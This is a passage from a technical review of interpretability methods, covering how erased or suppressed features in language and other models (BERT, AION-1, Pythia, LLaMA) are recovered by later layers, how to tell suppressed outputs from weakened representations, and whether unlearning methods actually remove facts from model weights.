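When BERT had to predict a hidden word, the pattern reversed, and part of speech recovered less after early erasures than after late ones. After an erasure at layer 2, every later probe scored between 32.7 and 42.1 percent, not far above the 31.76 percent for guessing. Without the erasure, a probe at the last layer scored 84.40 percent.

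A possible reason is that a visible word's state contains the word's identity, which usually reveals its part of speech. A hidden word's state lacks that identity until BERT predicts the word, which may not happen before the upper layers. But this doesn't explain why the part of speech wasn't recovered from the context in the ten layers after layer 2. INLP may have removed something else those layers needed, such as word-order information. The published comparison can't rule this out because it uses the unedited run as its baseline, not random removal. Elazar and colleagues say the patterns need further research, especially as the other features followed no consistent trend when the word was hidden.

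The effect on BERT's predictions roughly matches the pattern of recovery. For visible words, erasing part of speech did the most harm at layer 11, lowering accuracy by 40.99 points. For hidden words, it did the most harm around layer 3 and at layer 12. In *LEACE*, Belrose and colleagues repeated the experiment for visible words using the LEACE method. Predictions changed only mildly for erasures before layer 8 and most at layer 11. So early erasures may have had little effect because BERT rebuilds part of speech in time to use it, not because BERT doesn't use it.

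### Spatial extent in an astronomy model

A model can recover an erased feature in less than a full layer. In *A Mechanistic Interpretability Study of an Astronomy Foundation Model*, Zhang, Bietti and colleagues (2026) studied AION-1, a transformer trained on data from telescope surveys. Its 12-layer encoder receives nine tokens for a galaxy's brightness and related measurements, and 576 for patches of its image. They erased the feature for the galaxy's spatial extent, measured by how much of its light falls outside a small central circle.

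They applied LEACE to the output of layer 1, which removed a single direction, and then trained linear probes at every later stage. They also probed for redshift, the stretching of a galaxy's light that astronomers use to estimate its distance. The scores are R², the share of a feature's variance that a probe explains on new galaxies:

| Stage | Extent, unedited | Extent, after erasure | Redshift, unedited | Redshift, after erasure |
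|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 1, where the edit takes place | 0.903 | 0.000 | 0.820 | 0.715 |
| Layer 2, after attention | 0.912 | 0.909 | 0.823 | 0.817 |
| End of the encoder | 0.936 | 0.913 | 0.918 | 0.865 |

A single attention block made spatial extent almost as readable as it was before the erasure. As a control, Zhang and colleagues fitted the same kind of eraser to randomly shuffled labels. This control eraser left the score for extent at 0.902 after layer 1 and lowered the final score for redshift by only 0.011, compared with 0.054 for the real erasure.

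The probes read the average state over all of a galaxy's tokens, and the experimenters fitted the eraser to the same average, so LEACE's guarantee doesn't cover individual tokens. Suppose a galaxy has two tokens with states (y, y) and (y, −y), where y is its extent. The average is (y, 0), so an eraser fitted to averages deletes the first coordinate and leaves (0, y) and (0, −y). The new average is (0, 0), which contains no information about y, although each token still determines it. If an attention head then weights the first token by 3/4 and the second by 1/4, it can write (0, y/2) to both positions, and y is readable from the average again. Attention may have done something like this in AION-1. Zhang and colleagues leave open whether the encoder recomputes the erased representation or forms a different one.

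The redshift scores show why probing should continue to the end of the encoder. After the attention block of layer 2, the edited run scored only 0.006 below the unedited run, but by the end the gap was 0.054. The edit had evidently removed something that the probe at layer 2 could not detect and that later layers normally use to improve the estimate of redshift.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that the recovered version of spatial extent is not a complete substitute for the original. But extent and redshift may be correlated, and the score for redshift fell by 0.105 immediately after the edit, before any later layer had processed it. Some of the final loss may therefore come from redshift information that the eraser removed along with extent. The control with shuffled labels can't detect this, because its eraser has no particular connection to redshift. Their separate experiments with altered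 images are better evidence that the model uses extent. When they replaced each galaxy's image with a compact blob of the same brightness, the model's redshift predictions got worse, most of all for the most extended galaxies.

### A trace of memorised text in Pythia-70M

A partial recovery is harder to interpret, particularly if the edit was incomplete. Rupa and Andy (*Probe-Geometry Alignment*, 2026) looked for a general sign of memorisation in Pythia-70M, a six-layer language model that can recite the opening of the MIT software licence almost word for word. They paired each memorised text with a paraphrase in the same style that the model had not memorised. They trained a linear probe to separate the memorised texts from the paraphrases, and tested it on a pair it had not seen so that the probe couldn't succeed by recognising particular words.

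A probe might also pick up differences between texts that have nothing to do with memorisation. Rupa and Andy therefore trained a second probe to separate two sets of paraphrases and subtracted its accuracy from the first probe's. With seven texts, the difference peaked at 0.643 after layer 4.

Projecting out the probe's direction at layer 4 reduced the gap there from 0.643 to 0.161, and the gap partly recovered by layer 6. The average gap over the six layers fell from 0.323 to 0.193. Since the edit couldn't affect layers 1 to 3, the gaps at layers 5 and 6 must have been a combined total of about 0.30 below their unedited values. The unedited gap at layer 6 was only 0.241, so even a complete recovery would not have brought the gap back to 0.643.

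The model still recited the memorised texts. The average log-probability of their tokens fell by between 0.053 and 0.116 nats, which lowers the typical token probability by 5 to 11 percent, compared with about 2.5 percent for other text. Rupa and Andy conclude that the direction the probe reads is separate from whatever produces the recitation, and that later layers rebuild the memorisation signal.

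The remaining gap of 0.161 allows another explanation for the recovery. The projection may have left part of the signal linearly readable at layer 4, and later layers may have strengthened it. In a related experiment, Rupa and Andy removed one direction at a time, refitting the probe after each removal, and had to remove four before its accuracy fell below 55 percent. The small effect on recitation is therefore weak evidence that recitation doesn't depend on the signal, since the model may have used the part that the edit left.

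In the same study, Rupa and Andy also trained the model to make memorised texts and paraphrases look alike along the probe's direction. At the last layer, a new probe then put every text it had not seen into the wrong class. An accuracy this far below chance is not evidence of erasure, because reversing the probe's answers would make them all correct.

### Where a recovered feature comes from

Later layers can recover an erased feature from the edited states in four ways. Attention may copy it from another token position, a second linear copy may have survived at the edited position, the feature may have remained there in nonlinear form, or later layers may infer it from correlated features. Several of these can happen at once, so it helps to rule them out in a fixed order, starting with the test that takes the least work.

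A second linear copy, as in the earlier example with (p, p), is the easiest to find because the new probe in step 1 of the procedure can read it. If that probe succeeds, the edit never fully erased the feature, so later layers haven't recovered it. To check whether an apparent recovery depended on such a copy, the experimenter can replace the single projection with LEACE. The experimenter should fit LEACE to the individual states at the edited position, not to averages over positions.

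To test whether later layers copy the feature from other positions, the experimenter can erase it at every position. Removing only each word's own part of speech from its state may not be enough. In "the old dog barked", the state at "barked" may also record that the previous word was a noun, and a BERT head can copy that information back to "dog". So the eraser at each position has to target the part of speech of "dog" as well as that of the word at that position. It also has to cover every token, including the special markers that BERT adds to its input. Elazar and colleagues did not apply INLP to those markers, so attention could have read the feature from them.

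Blocking attention is often simpler. The experimenter replaces each later attention block's output at the edited position with that block's average output over many inputs. The average is the same for every input, so it can't bring in information about the current one, and if the feature still returns, it must come from the edited position. Outputs from the unedited run are unsuitable replacements because they may contain the erased feature. Using averages also removes everything else the later layers get from the context, so the result should be compared with an unedited state that has attention blocked in the same way.

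When attention is blocked and no linear copy remains, the feature may still be present in nonlinear form, as in the product code. In Saillenfest and Lemberger's experiment on dialect in tweets, nonlinear probes identified the dialect with 84.5 percent accuracy after LEACE, compared with 88.0 percent before.

Repeating the experiment with a nonlinear eraser can test whether the later layers use a nonlinear remnant of the feature. They probably do if the feature returns after LEACE but not after a nonlinear erasure that changes the rest of the state about as much. The later layers must be able to use the nonlinear eraser's output, and the experimenter has to check that the eraser doesn't add information. *Slowing Learning by Erasing Simple Features* (2025) describes a quadratic eraser that introduced more complex patterns, which networks trained on the erased data learned to use. These networks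 learned more slowly at first, but after about 16 rounds of training their loss dropped sharply and ended below that of networks trained on the original data.

Inference from correlated features is the hardest case to distinguish from a nonlinear remnant. After part of speech is erased, the state may still encode which word is present, and a later layer can infer that "table" is a noun because it usually is. To tell the two cases apart, the experimenter needs inputs that share the correlated feature but differ in the target feature. For example, the word "love" is a verb in "they love music" and a noun in "their love lasted".

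Suppose that the experimenter has erased part of speech at "love" in both sentences and blocked attention, and that a probe at a later layer can read it again. The experimenter now takes the edited state of "love" from the noun sentence and patches it into the run for the verb sentence. If the later layers only infer the part of speech from the word, the patch makes no difference, because the word is the same. If the edited state still records that "love" was a noun, the probe's answer changes from verb to noun. Repeating this for many ambiguous words shows how much of the recovery depends on each source. The experimenter can score the patches with the measure used in *Refit the Probe*:

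r = (s_patched − s_recipient) / (s_donor − s_recipient)

Here s is the probe's score for "noun", the donor is the run that supplied the state, and the recipient is the run that received it. A value of 1 means the answer follows the patched state completely, and 0 means the patch has no effect.

With attention running normally, the same patch distinguishes the edited position from the others. The original experiment, described in *Refit the Probe*, used the model's own output scores instead of a probe's. It was run on Mamba-130M, a language model that passes information between positions with a running memory instead of attention. Near the end of the network, the experiment replaced the state at one position, taken from a corrupted input, with the state from a clean one. The one remaining layer still received corrupted states at every other position, yet r was close to 1, so by that depth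 the patched position already held nearly everything the answer required.

### Erasing the feature at every layer

If later layers rebuild a feature, the experimenter can erase it again at each of them, most simply by removing the same direction every time. *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) did this in an 80-layer language model, using a direction linked to a type of response called a derail. The direction was removed at all 80 layers because later layers could have rewritten it after an edit at only one. The number of derails fell from 21 to 9 out of 50 in one test and from 23 to 5 out of 50 in another. Removing a random direction instead left 19 and 23. But removing the same direction at every layer doesn't stop a later layer from writing the feature along a different one.

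Concept scrubbing, which Belrose and colleagues introduced in *LEACE*, fits a new eraser at each layer. The experimenter fits LEACE to the first layer's inputs, edits them, and runs the layer, then repeats these steps on the inputs that each later layer receives. Each edit changes the states that later layers receive, so erasers fitted to the unedited model might not suit them, although fitting them all that way would be quicker.

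Belrose and colleagues scrubbed part of speech from three LLaMA and four Pythia models. They used about 4.2 million automatically tagged tokens to fit the erasers and another 4.2 million to measure how well each model still predicted text. The table gives the loss in bits per byte, where lower is better:

| Condition | LLaMA 7B | LLaMA 13B | LLaMA 30B | Pythia 160M | Pythia 1.4B | Pythia 6.9B | Pythia 12B |
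|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 0.69 | 0.66 | 0.62 | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.64 | 0.62 |
| Random erasure | 0.69 | 0.66 | 0.62 | 0.99 | 0.72 | 0.66 | 0.63 |
| LEACE | 1.73 | 1.84 | 1.96 | 2.79 | 2.25 | 3.57 | 3.20 |
| SAL | 3.24 | 3.26 | 3.16 | 3.53 | 3.44 | 4.17 | 4.69 |
| Word frequencies only | 2.90 | 2.90 | 2.90 | 2.66 | 2.66 | 2.66 | 2.66 |

For LLaMA 7B, the perplexity per byte (2 to the power of the loss) rose from 1.6 to 3.3. SAL is an older linear eraser that doesn't adjust for correlations between coordinates. The last row is the loss of a predictor that uses only how often each token occurs.

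Belrose and colleagues take these results as strong evidence that language models rely heavily on linearly encoded part of speech. They also point out that SAL alone would have led them to overestimate its importance, because SAL removes more of the other information. The same objection applies to LEACE to a lesser degree. After scrubbing with LEACE, three of the four Pythia models did worse than the predictor based on frequencies, which has no information about the part of speech of the surrounding words. Losing that information therefore can't fully explain why these models did so poorly.

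Small errors can build up over many layers. Each layer reads an edited vector, so its output differs slightly from normal. The next layer's input includes this difference and is also edited, so its output differs further. By the last layer, the stream may be unlike anything in training, even if each eraser made the smallest change that linear guardedness allows.

The random control underestimates this effect. Belrose and colleagues chose a new random subspace for each batch of text but removed that same subspace at every layer, whereas LEACE removes a different one at each layer. With about 17 directions per layer, the control removes about 17 directions in total for each batch, while LEACE can remove more than 500 over the 32 layers of LLaMA 7B. As in amnesic probing, the control matches the number of directions but not the size of the change. *Decomposing the Depth Profile of Fine-Tuning*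 (2026) reports a stricter control for LEACE at single layers of BERT, using a random erasure matched to the energy of the real one. For concept scrubbing, the closest equivalent would be to scrub an unrelated feature with the same number of classes, using erasers that change the inputs by about the same amount at each layer.

Scrubbing also leaves part-of-speech information in the residual stream. Belrose and colleagues edited the normalised vector that each layer reads, but not the stream itself. The loss therefore reflects how much the layers depend on reading part of speech linearly, not the effect of removing it from the stream. Nonlinear traces also remain available to every MLP block, so the experiment could underestimate how much a model uses the feature.

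*Analyzing the Inner Workings of Transformers in Compositional Generalization* (2025) applied concept scrubbing to the syntactic relations in models trained for translation and semantic parsing. Linear probes on the last encoder layer then reached at most 9.7 percent accuracy. The paper concludes that nonlinear traces should have had a negligible effect, but a linear probe would miss those traces even if they were strong. Nonlinear probes on the scrubbed inputs of each layer would be a better check.

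An experimenter can test whether recovery hid the effect of a single erasure without erasing the feature at every layer. If a feature erased at layer 5 returns at layer 7, it may be enough to erase it again at layers 6 and 7 and compare the output with that of the single edit. Erasing an unrelated feature at the same three layers shows how much of the additional damage comes from making more edits. Any damage beyond that suggests the model was using the recovered feature.

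## Telling a suppressed output from a weakened representation

When a feature stops appearing in a model's output, the output layer may have stopped responding to the feature while the residual stream still carries it at full strength, or the feature's contribution to the stream may have shrunk. The feature is missing from the output in both cases, so the experimenter has to examine the residual stream itself.

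It is difficult to tell a suppressed output from a weakened representation in a language model because nobody knows exactly what each feature contributes to the residual stream. *Hidden, Not Deleted* (Samanta, Singh and Chaudhuri, 2026) used a model small enough that each feature's contribution was known. The model is not a transformer. It has no attention or residual stream, and its basic form has only one hidden layer, so it can show what is possible but not what happens in language models.

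### A model with known contributions

The model is an autoencoder, a network that learns to reproduce its input after squeezing it through a narrow middle. The input x has 16 numbers, one for each feature. A feature is present with probability 0.1 and then has a size between 0.2 and 1. Otherwise its number is 0. The network computes

h = Ex and x̂ = ReLU(Uh + b)

The encoder E turns the input into a hidden state h of four numbers, which corresponds to the residual stream. The decoder weights U and biases b turn h into 16 outputs. Feature B adds e_B·x_B to h, where e_B is B's column of E and x_B is its input value. The length of e_B measures how strongly h represents B.

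With 16 features in four dimensions, some feature directions have to overlap. In the main experiments, Samanta and colleagues gave features A and B opposite directions on one axis, so that e_A = −e_B. Together the two features contribute e_B(x_B − x_A), so projecting out this axis removes both contributions. In 30 such models, the projection raised the mean squared error for A from 0.0203 to 0.0457, and LEACE raised it to 0.0440.

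If the directions are not exactly opposite, a linear edit can remove B and leave A unchanged, but it has to stretch some other vectors. Samanta and colleagues prove that the largest stretch is at least 1/√(1 − ρ²), where ρ is the cosine between the two directions. This bound is 2.3 for ρ = −0.9 and 7.1 for ρ = −0.99, and no such edit exists at ρ = −1.

Ordinary training can also produce opposite pairs. In 1,200 runs with a freely trained encoder, the cosine ended below −0.9 in 5 percent of models when A and B occurred independently, and in 48 percent when they never occurred together.

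To suppress B, Samanta and colleagues first trained the decoder to reconstruct all 16 features and then continued with the loss

L = (1/16) Σ (x̂_i − x_i)² + x̂_B²

The added term penalises any report of B, while the sum still rewards a correct one. If B has size t, the output that minimises its part of the loss is t/17, so an ideal solution would rank all inputs as before. But training pushed B's output to zero on almost every input.

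### Restoring one bias

In the first experiment, the encoder stayed fixed during suppression, so the hidden state necessarily carried B as before. It was unclear how much of the output layer had to change back before the model could detect B again.

Samanta and colleagues used AUROC to measure how well the output ranks inputs with B above inputs without it. An output that is always zero scores 0.5, the chance level. Across 100 models with an opposite pair, the suppressed output scored 0.505. Restoring B's bias, a single number, to its earlier value raised the score to 0.815. In a separate group of 30 models, AUROC was 0.853 before suppression and 0.820 after the same repair.

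This works because suppression had pushed B's score below the point where ReLU outputs zero, without destroying the order of the scores. Suppose each unit of B raises the score by 1, each unit of A lowers it by 1, and suppression has moved the bias from −0.1 to −1.5. For features of size 0.8, the outputs are:

| Input | Score before ReLU | Suppressed output | Output with old bias | Absolute value of score |
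|---|---|---|---|---|
| B only | −0.7 | 0 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| A only | −2.3 | 0 | 0 | 2.3 |
| Neither | −1.5 | 0 | 0 | 1.5 |

The old bias lifts only the highest score above zero. Taking the absolute value also makes the output respond again, but the response is strongest when only A is present.

The trained models behaved the same way. On inputs with B, the two repairs reduced the mean squared error by similar amounts, from 0.397 for the suppressed output to 0.223 for the restored bias and 0.229 for the absolute value. On inputs without B, the error was 0.0014 for the restored bias and 0.912 for the absolute value. The absolute value had an AUROC of only 0.159, which fell to zero in all 100 models when inputs with only B were compared to inputs with only A. An experimenter who tested only inputs with B would have mistaken the absolute value's lower error for a recovery.

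Samanta and colleagues ran one test on a transformer, a two-layer model with a vocabulary of 32 tokens. Changing the output bias of a suppressed token raised its average probability from 0.0031 to 0.0035. But raising a token's bias raises its probability whatever the input, so, as they acknowledge, the result is not evidence of selective recovery without a comparison on inputs that lack the target.

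Even restoring the bias recovered only part of the detection. At a threshold that gave about 1 percent false alarms, the output detected 35.5 percent of the inputs with B. Some errors are unavoidable because different inputs can produce the same h. An input with A at 0.3 and no B gives the same h as one with A at 0.6 and B at 0.3, if the other features match. No method that uses only h could distinguish these two inputs, even before suppression.

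The output layer's design also affects what a silent output means. With GELU in place of ReLU, suppression reduced the output's typical size from 0.136 to 0.007, but AUROC fell only from 0.853 to 0.851, so the output still ranked the inputs almost as well as before. With an extra trainable layer between the hidden state and the output, restoring the bias raised AUROC from 0.509 to only 0.538, far below the original 0.787, because suppression had changed the extra layer too.

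### When the encoder can change

Samanta and colleagues then let the encoder train during suppression, at the same rate as the decoder. The average length of e_B fell from 0.2000 to 0.0023. Restoring the bias no longer helped (AUROC 0.501), and the AUROC of a linear probe on the hidden state fell from 0.867 to 0.511.

A stronger probe could still detect B, even though these results look like deletion. Gradient-boosted trees, which combine many small decision trees that compare coordinates with thresholds, reached an AUROC of 0.722, down from 0.931 before suppression. When Samanta and colleagues added Gaussian noise at 10 percent of the hidden state's original typical size, the trees scored 0.502, compared with 0.915 before suppression at the same noise level. Suppression had weakened the contribution enough for this noise to hide it, but had not removed it.

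Without noise, a linear probe can normally compensate for shrinkage. Here, however, 15 other features share the same four dimensions, and four weights can't cancel all of them. The trees can exploit the roughly 21 percent of inputs that contain none of the other 15 features, where the hidden state is exactly zero without B and slightly different from zero with it. A probe that was right on these inputs and guessed on the rest would have an AUROC of about 0.68, so these inputs may explain most of the trees' success. Noise would hide the small difference from zero.

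The outcome was less extreme in 30 models that learned their own encoders from the start. After suppression, the trees scored 0.777 without noise and 0.585 with it, so some of the signal was still strong enough to detect despite the noise.

### Why training the other outputs weakens a feature

The obvious explanation for the shrinkage is that the penalty on B's output drove it. To check, Samanta and colleagues took the 30 models they had suppressed with a fixed encoder, unfroze the encoder, and continued training in three ways:

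| Further training | Length of e_B | Linear probe | Tree probe | Tree probe with noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.2000 | 0.867 | 0.931 | 0.915 |
| Other 15 outputs, B present as usual | 0.0025 | 0.508 | 0.718 | 0.506 |
| Other 15 outputs, B always set to 0 | 0.2000 | 0.702 | 0.927 | 0.915 |
| B's output only | 0.1756 | 0.882 | 0.944 | 0.923 |

Training only the other outputs weakened B almost as much as training everything did, even though the loss did not include B's output. Training only B's output, with the penalty, barely weakened B.

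The reason is interference. The output for another feature, C, takes a weighted sum u_C·h, which includes the term (u_C·e_B)x_B. In these data B is independent of C, so the term can't help to predict C and only adds error. For a linear decoder, B's contribution raises the loss on the other outputs by

(Var(x_B)/16) · Σ (u_i·e_B)²

where the sum runs over the 15 other outputs. Gradient descent can lower this cost by shrinking e_B. If the decoder stays fixed, the pull weakens in proportion as e_B shrinks, so the contribution approaches zero without reaching it. Any part of e_B that no other output reads costs nothing and does not shrink. With ReLU outputs, the formula holds only if B does not affect which outputs are active.

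Before suppression, B's output counteracts this pull because it depends on the contribution to report B. When Samanta and colleagues trained the encoder further without the penalty, e_B ended with an average length of 0.34. Suppression removes most of the benefit of carrying B, but the interference remains.

The argument relies on B being independent of the other features, which is often false in language. For instance, a subject's number helps predict the verb's form, so training on other outputs could reward the model for keeping information about number. Samanta and colleagues don't claim that language models follow the same dynamics.

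In the row with B set to zero, the contribution of B kept its exact length, but the linear probe's AUROC fell from 0.867 to 0.702 because the encoder had changed the directions of the other features. A linear probe's score for a feature can therefore fall solely because other features changed.

### Image facts in the stream and in the logits

Large models also represent facts that their answers leave out. *What do your logits know?* tested three vision-language models, which take images as well as text, on questions such as "Is there a blue cylinder in the image?" and requested one-word replies. Many of the images were artificial scenes of three to ten simple objects, with labels giving the correct colour, size and material of each object.

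The study trained linear probes on three kinds of data, all taken at the point where each model produces its answer. The first was the residual stream at whichever layer worked best. The second was the trajectory of a few tokens' estimated logits through all the layers. These estimates came from a tuned lens, which learns a map for each layer from its state to an estimate of the final logits. The third was the final logits of a fixed set of tokens. The study put all questions about one image in either the training set or the test set.

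The results for Llama-3.2-11B-Vision were as follows. "Target" means the object in the question, and the first three columns give accuracy averaged over the possible values:

| Data for the probe | Target colour | Target material | Target size | Average error in number of other objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Residual stream, best layer | 0.78 | 0.78 | 0.83 | 0.73 |
| Trajectory of "Yes" and "No" | 0.66 | 0.66 | 0.73 | 1.32 |
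| Final logits, "Yes" and "No" | 0.14 | 0.51 | 0.55 | 1.78 |
| Final logits, about 80 tokens | 0.75 | 0.65 | 0.72 | 1.18 |
| Final logits, about 600 tokens | 0.78 | 0.76 | 0.81 | 0.88 |
| Baseline | 0.12 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 2.00 |

The logits for "Yes" and "No" reveal very little about the objects. But the logits of about 80 tokens reveal roughly as much as a trajectory with the same number of values, and those of 600 tokens reveal nearly as much as the best layer of the residual stream. Many commercial services expose the top 20 logits. Probes given only those logits for each question still did better than chance on several properties, with an accuracy of up to 0.66 for the target's size.

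This much information in the logits is unsurprising. They are weighted sums of the normalised final state, and a vocabulary has many more tokens than the stream has dimensions, so the full set of logits generally determines that state. The study's contribution is showing how few logits are enough.

Some of the decodable facts may come from the question instead of the image. Most questions named one property besides the shape, often the colour, and a probe could decode that word from the state. The study therefore scored mentioned and unmentioned properties separately. Probes on the logits could predict both above chance, though they did better on the mentioned ones. The other objects are a stricter test because the question doesn't name them. In the best layer, a probe predicted the number of other objects with an average error of 0.73.

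The study goes too far in describing the stream as an "oracle" that retains everything about the scene. Even at the best layer, probes on the Llama model reached only 0.56 and 0.60 accuracy for two of the four other background properties, where chance is 0.50. Nonlinear probes might do better, and the missing information may still be available at the image token positions.

### Answers in the hidden states after unlearning

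Unlearning methods train a model further so that it behaves as if it had never seen certain material. In *Do LLMs Really Forget?*, Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues (2026) argue that these methods mostly suppress the output and leave the answers in the residual stream.

The final state can store an answer along a direction that has no effect on the output. Adding a vector v to that state changes the logits by Wv, where W is the matrix that turns states into logits. If Wv has the same value for every token, such as 2, the softmax cancels it and the probabilities stay the same.

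Reisizadeh and colleagues base a theorem on this idea. It gives a lower bound on the information in the state and an upper bound on the information in the output. The theorem assumes that the state varies randomly in a way unrelated to the prompt, but a transformer's state is a fixed function of its prompt. The cancellation doesn't depend on that assumption.

The experiment used a new decoder at each layer of models that had undergone unlearning, trained to produce the correct answers from that layer's states. Each decoder started as a copy of the model's own output layer. It was trained on 80 percent of the question–answer pairs about the material the models were meant to forget and tested on the other 20 percent.

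One question, based on a BBC news article, asks what year Paul O'Grady hosted a stag party for Elton John and David Furnish. The answer is 2005. Three Llama-2-7b models, each treated with a different unlearning method, began their answers with 2004, 2001 and 2000, but decoders at layer 28 produced 2005 for all three. On the full set of news questions, decoders in the last layers scored higher than the models' output for every unlearning method.

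However, the model's outputs still overlapped with the correct answers after unlearning. On a scale of 0 to 100, the overlap was 63.7 before unlearning and between 38.7 and 53.4 after the five existing methods. Those methods were better at suppressing exact wording, lowering that score from 56.3 to between 0 and 22.5.

### Whether the decoder learned the answers itself

A decoder of this kind has about 131 million weights for Llama-2-7b but trained on only about 80 pairs for the news questions, so it could easily memorise them. In *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026), 591 nonlinear probes fitted their training data well, but 426 failed almost completely on test data. Reisizadeh and colleagues ruled out this kind of memorisation by testing on held-out questions.

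Reisizadeh and colleagues describe splitting the data by question, which doesn't rule out answers that the decoder can infer from its training pairs. One of their three benchmarks has 400 questions about 20 invented authors. If the same author appears in both the training and test sets, a decoder that has learned the author's country from one answer may guess the birthplace in another. The paper doesn't mention keeping all of an author's questions in the same set.

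Other answers may come from general knowledge. Elton John and David Furnish entered a civil partnership in December 2005, and the press covered it widely. A model that had never seen the article could therefore connect the stag party with 2005, and a decoder trained to give short factual answers might output that year.

Mutual information can't distinguish a suppressed output from a weakened representation. If a state identifies the question, and each question on a fixed list has one answer, the state determines the answer even in a model that never learned it. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, avoid this problem by keeping the question fixed and varying the answer. For example, the World Health Organization was founded in 1948. If the weights after unlearning would not be predictably different had it been founded in 1949 and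 training reflected that, they contain no information about the answer.

The most direct control is to train the same kind of decoder on a model that never saw the material. The news benchmark in *MUSE* (Lee, Huang and colleagues, 2024) already includes such a reference model, trained only on the articles to be kept. According to *Unilogit* (2025), all the articles appeared after August 2023, so Llama-2-7b had not seen them in its original training either. If a decoder scored 50 on the unlearned model and 45 on the reference model, only 5 points would be evidence of leakage. Reisizadeh and colleagues report no such comparison, so the size of the leak remains unknown.

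The paper's own unlearning method, PARS, provides some indirect evidence. It trains a model so that decoders at several layers fail, while other terms in the loss preserve the rest of the model's knowledge. After 75 steps of retraining on a small part of the forgotten news, the PARS model scored 26.8 for exact wording, compared with 41.3 for SAM, an earlier method designed to resist such retraining. There would be little reason for this difference if the decoders had read only what they had learned themselves. The paper describes the improvement as 61 percent, but these two scores give a 35 percent reduction.

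Another control is to use facts that can't be inferred from one another. Deeb and Roger split the facts to forget into two sets, T and V, retrained the unlearned model on T, and tested it on V. To confirm that V can't be inferred from T, you can take a model that has learned neither set, train it on T, and check that its accuracy on V does not rise. Deeb and Roger's cleanest dataset pairs random names with random birth years, so learning one fact doesn't help a model predict another.

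For facts from a model's original training, retraining on T brought accuracy on V to at least 88 percent of what the original model reached after the same retraining. Part of that accuracy comes from guessing, because the questions were multiple choice. For example, with four options and an original accuracy of 70 percent, recovering 88 percent of that accuracy would restore about 81 percent of the advantage over guessing. Deeb and Roger also found that testing on facts added by later fine-tuning, like those in the news benchmark, can make unlearning look more robust than it is for facts from the original training.

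Deeb and Roger's test changes the weights, so a fact it recovers was somewhere in the model but not necessarily in the residual stream when the unlearned model read the question. Conversely, when a decoder fails, the model may still store the fact but not have written it into the stream for that prompt. Deeb and Roger note that probes perform poorly on models treated with RMU, an unlearning method that disturbs the hidden states, yet suitable prompts can still extract the knowledge.

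## Running the tests in order on a worked example

A projection misses copies of a feature on other axes, a probe gives no evidence of use, and an edit at one token position leaves the other positions intact. A researcher who suspects that a component has removed a feature can cover these gaps by running the tests in order:

1. State the claim. Name the feature, the layer, the token position and the kind of input, and choose the class of probes and the noise level before looking at any results.
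2. Locate the suspected erasure by finding a component whose write opposes an earlier write.
3. Block it. Hide the earlier write from that component alone, and confirm that the feature's contribution returns.
4. Train fresh linear and nonlinear probes just before and just after the component.
5. Intervene on what remains. Erase or flip each copy that the probes found, and compare the change in output with that of control edits.
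6. Probe later layers and other token positions. If the feature returns, block attention to find out where it came from.
7. State the verdict together with its scope, which is everything fixed in step 1.

### A bit with a second copy

Let the feature be a bit z, which is +1 or −1 with equal probability. An early component writes z on axis 1 of the residual stream. An MLP block then stores a random sign s on axis 2 and the product s·z on axis 3, where s is unrelated to z. Finally, an attention head writes −0.99z on axis 1:

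| | Axis 1 | Axis 2 | Axis 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the head | z | s | s·z |
| After the head | 0.01z | s | s·z |

Every read of the stream includes independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation 0.1 on each axis. A later MLP block multiplies axes 2 and 3, using the two neurons from the product code, and writes the result to axis 4. The model answers "yes" if the result is positive and "no" otherwise.

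We test the claim that the head removes z from this position. The claim has to hold for nonlinear probes too because, as *LEACE* notes, a probe's failure to recover z rules out the model using z only if the probe is expressive enough relative to the model.

The result also depends on the inputs. When Samanta and colleagues restored the bias of a suppressed feature, the output separated inputs containing only that feature from inputs containing only its opposite with an AUROC of 0.946. When other features were also present, the AUROC for detecting the feature was 0.840.

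### Locating and blocking the head

The head's write has a projection ratio of −0.99 to the early write, and the stream's ratio falls from 1 to 0.01. When the researcher hides the early write from the head, as in the gelu-4l experiment, the head writes nothing on axis 1 and the stream's ratio returns to 1.

The blocking test establishes learned cancellation on axis 1 but nothing about the other axes. *An adversarial example for direct logit attribution* defines erasure as a sequence in which one component writes to the residual stream, others read its output, and a later component cancels it. The components that read the output before it is cancelled are the obvious places to look for a copy, and the MLP block is one of them in this example.

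### Probing both sides of the head

The probes have these accuracies:

| Probe | Before the head | After the head |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic, axis 1 only | Nearly 100% | 54.0% |
| Logistic, all three axes | Nearly 100% | 54.0% |
| Sign of the product of axes 2 and 3 | Nearly 100% | Nearly 100% |

On axis 1, the noise formula gives an accuracy of Φ(0.01/0.1) = Φ(0.1), or 54.0 percent. Adding the other two axes doesn't help a logistic probe, because neither covaries with z and the training loss is lowest when both have zero weight. As in the product code, a hand-picked linear rule can still be right 75 percent of the time.

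The product gives the wrong answer only if noise reverses the sign of exactly one of its two factors. Each factor is ten standard deviations from zero, so this happens less than once in 10²² examples.

Splitting the examples by s would also reveal the copy, but only if the researcher looks at each group's result separately. Axis 3, used as a score for z, has an AUROC of 1 where s = +1 and 0 where s = −1, which average to 0.5. He et al. warn that an average over groups can hide a group in which the score works well.

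A real stream has thousands of axes, and the researcher doesn't know which two to multiply. With 4,096 axes, there are about 8.4 million pairs. Glasgow (2023), in *SGD Finds then Tunes Features in Two-Layer Neural Networks*, proves that a small ReLU network can learn the product of two coordinates out of d from a number of examples proportional to d times a power of log d. The proof assumes the coordinates are independent random signs, which isn't true of real states. But it suggests that a nonlinear probe with only a few thousand training examples could easily miss a product code in a stream of this width.

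An untrained copy of the model again provides a baseline for the high score before the head. *Represented Is Not Computed* (2026) compares the two scores by dividing the gain from training by the gap between the untrained score and a perfect score. If R² is 0.90 before training and 0.96 after, training has closed 60 percent of the gap.

### Editing what remains

Erasing axis 1 leaves every answer unchanged, but this edit moves the state by only 0.01 and could have little effect even if the later block used the axis. Setting axis 1 to +1 or −1 at random is a stronger test. The answers still don't change, so the later block doesn't depend on axis 1.

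As in the product code, flipping the sign of axis 3 reverses every answer, and flipping axes 2 and 3 together changes none.

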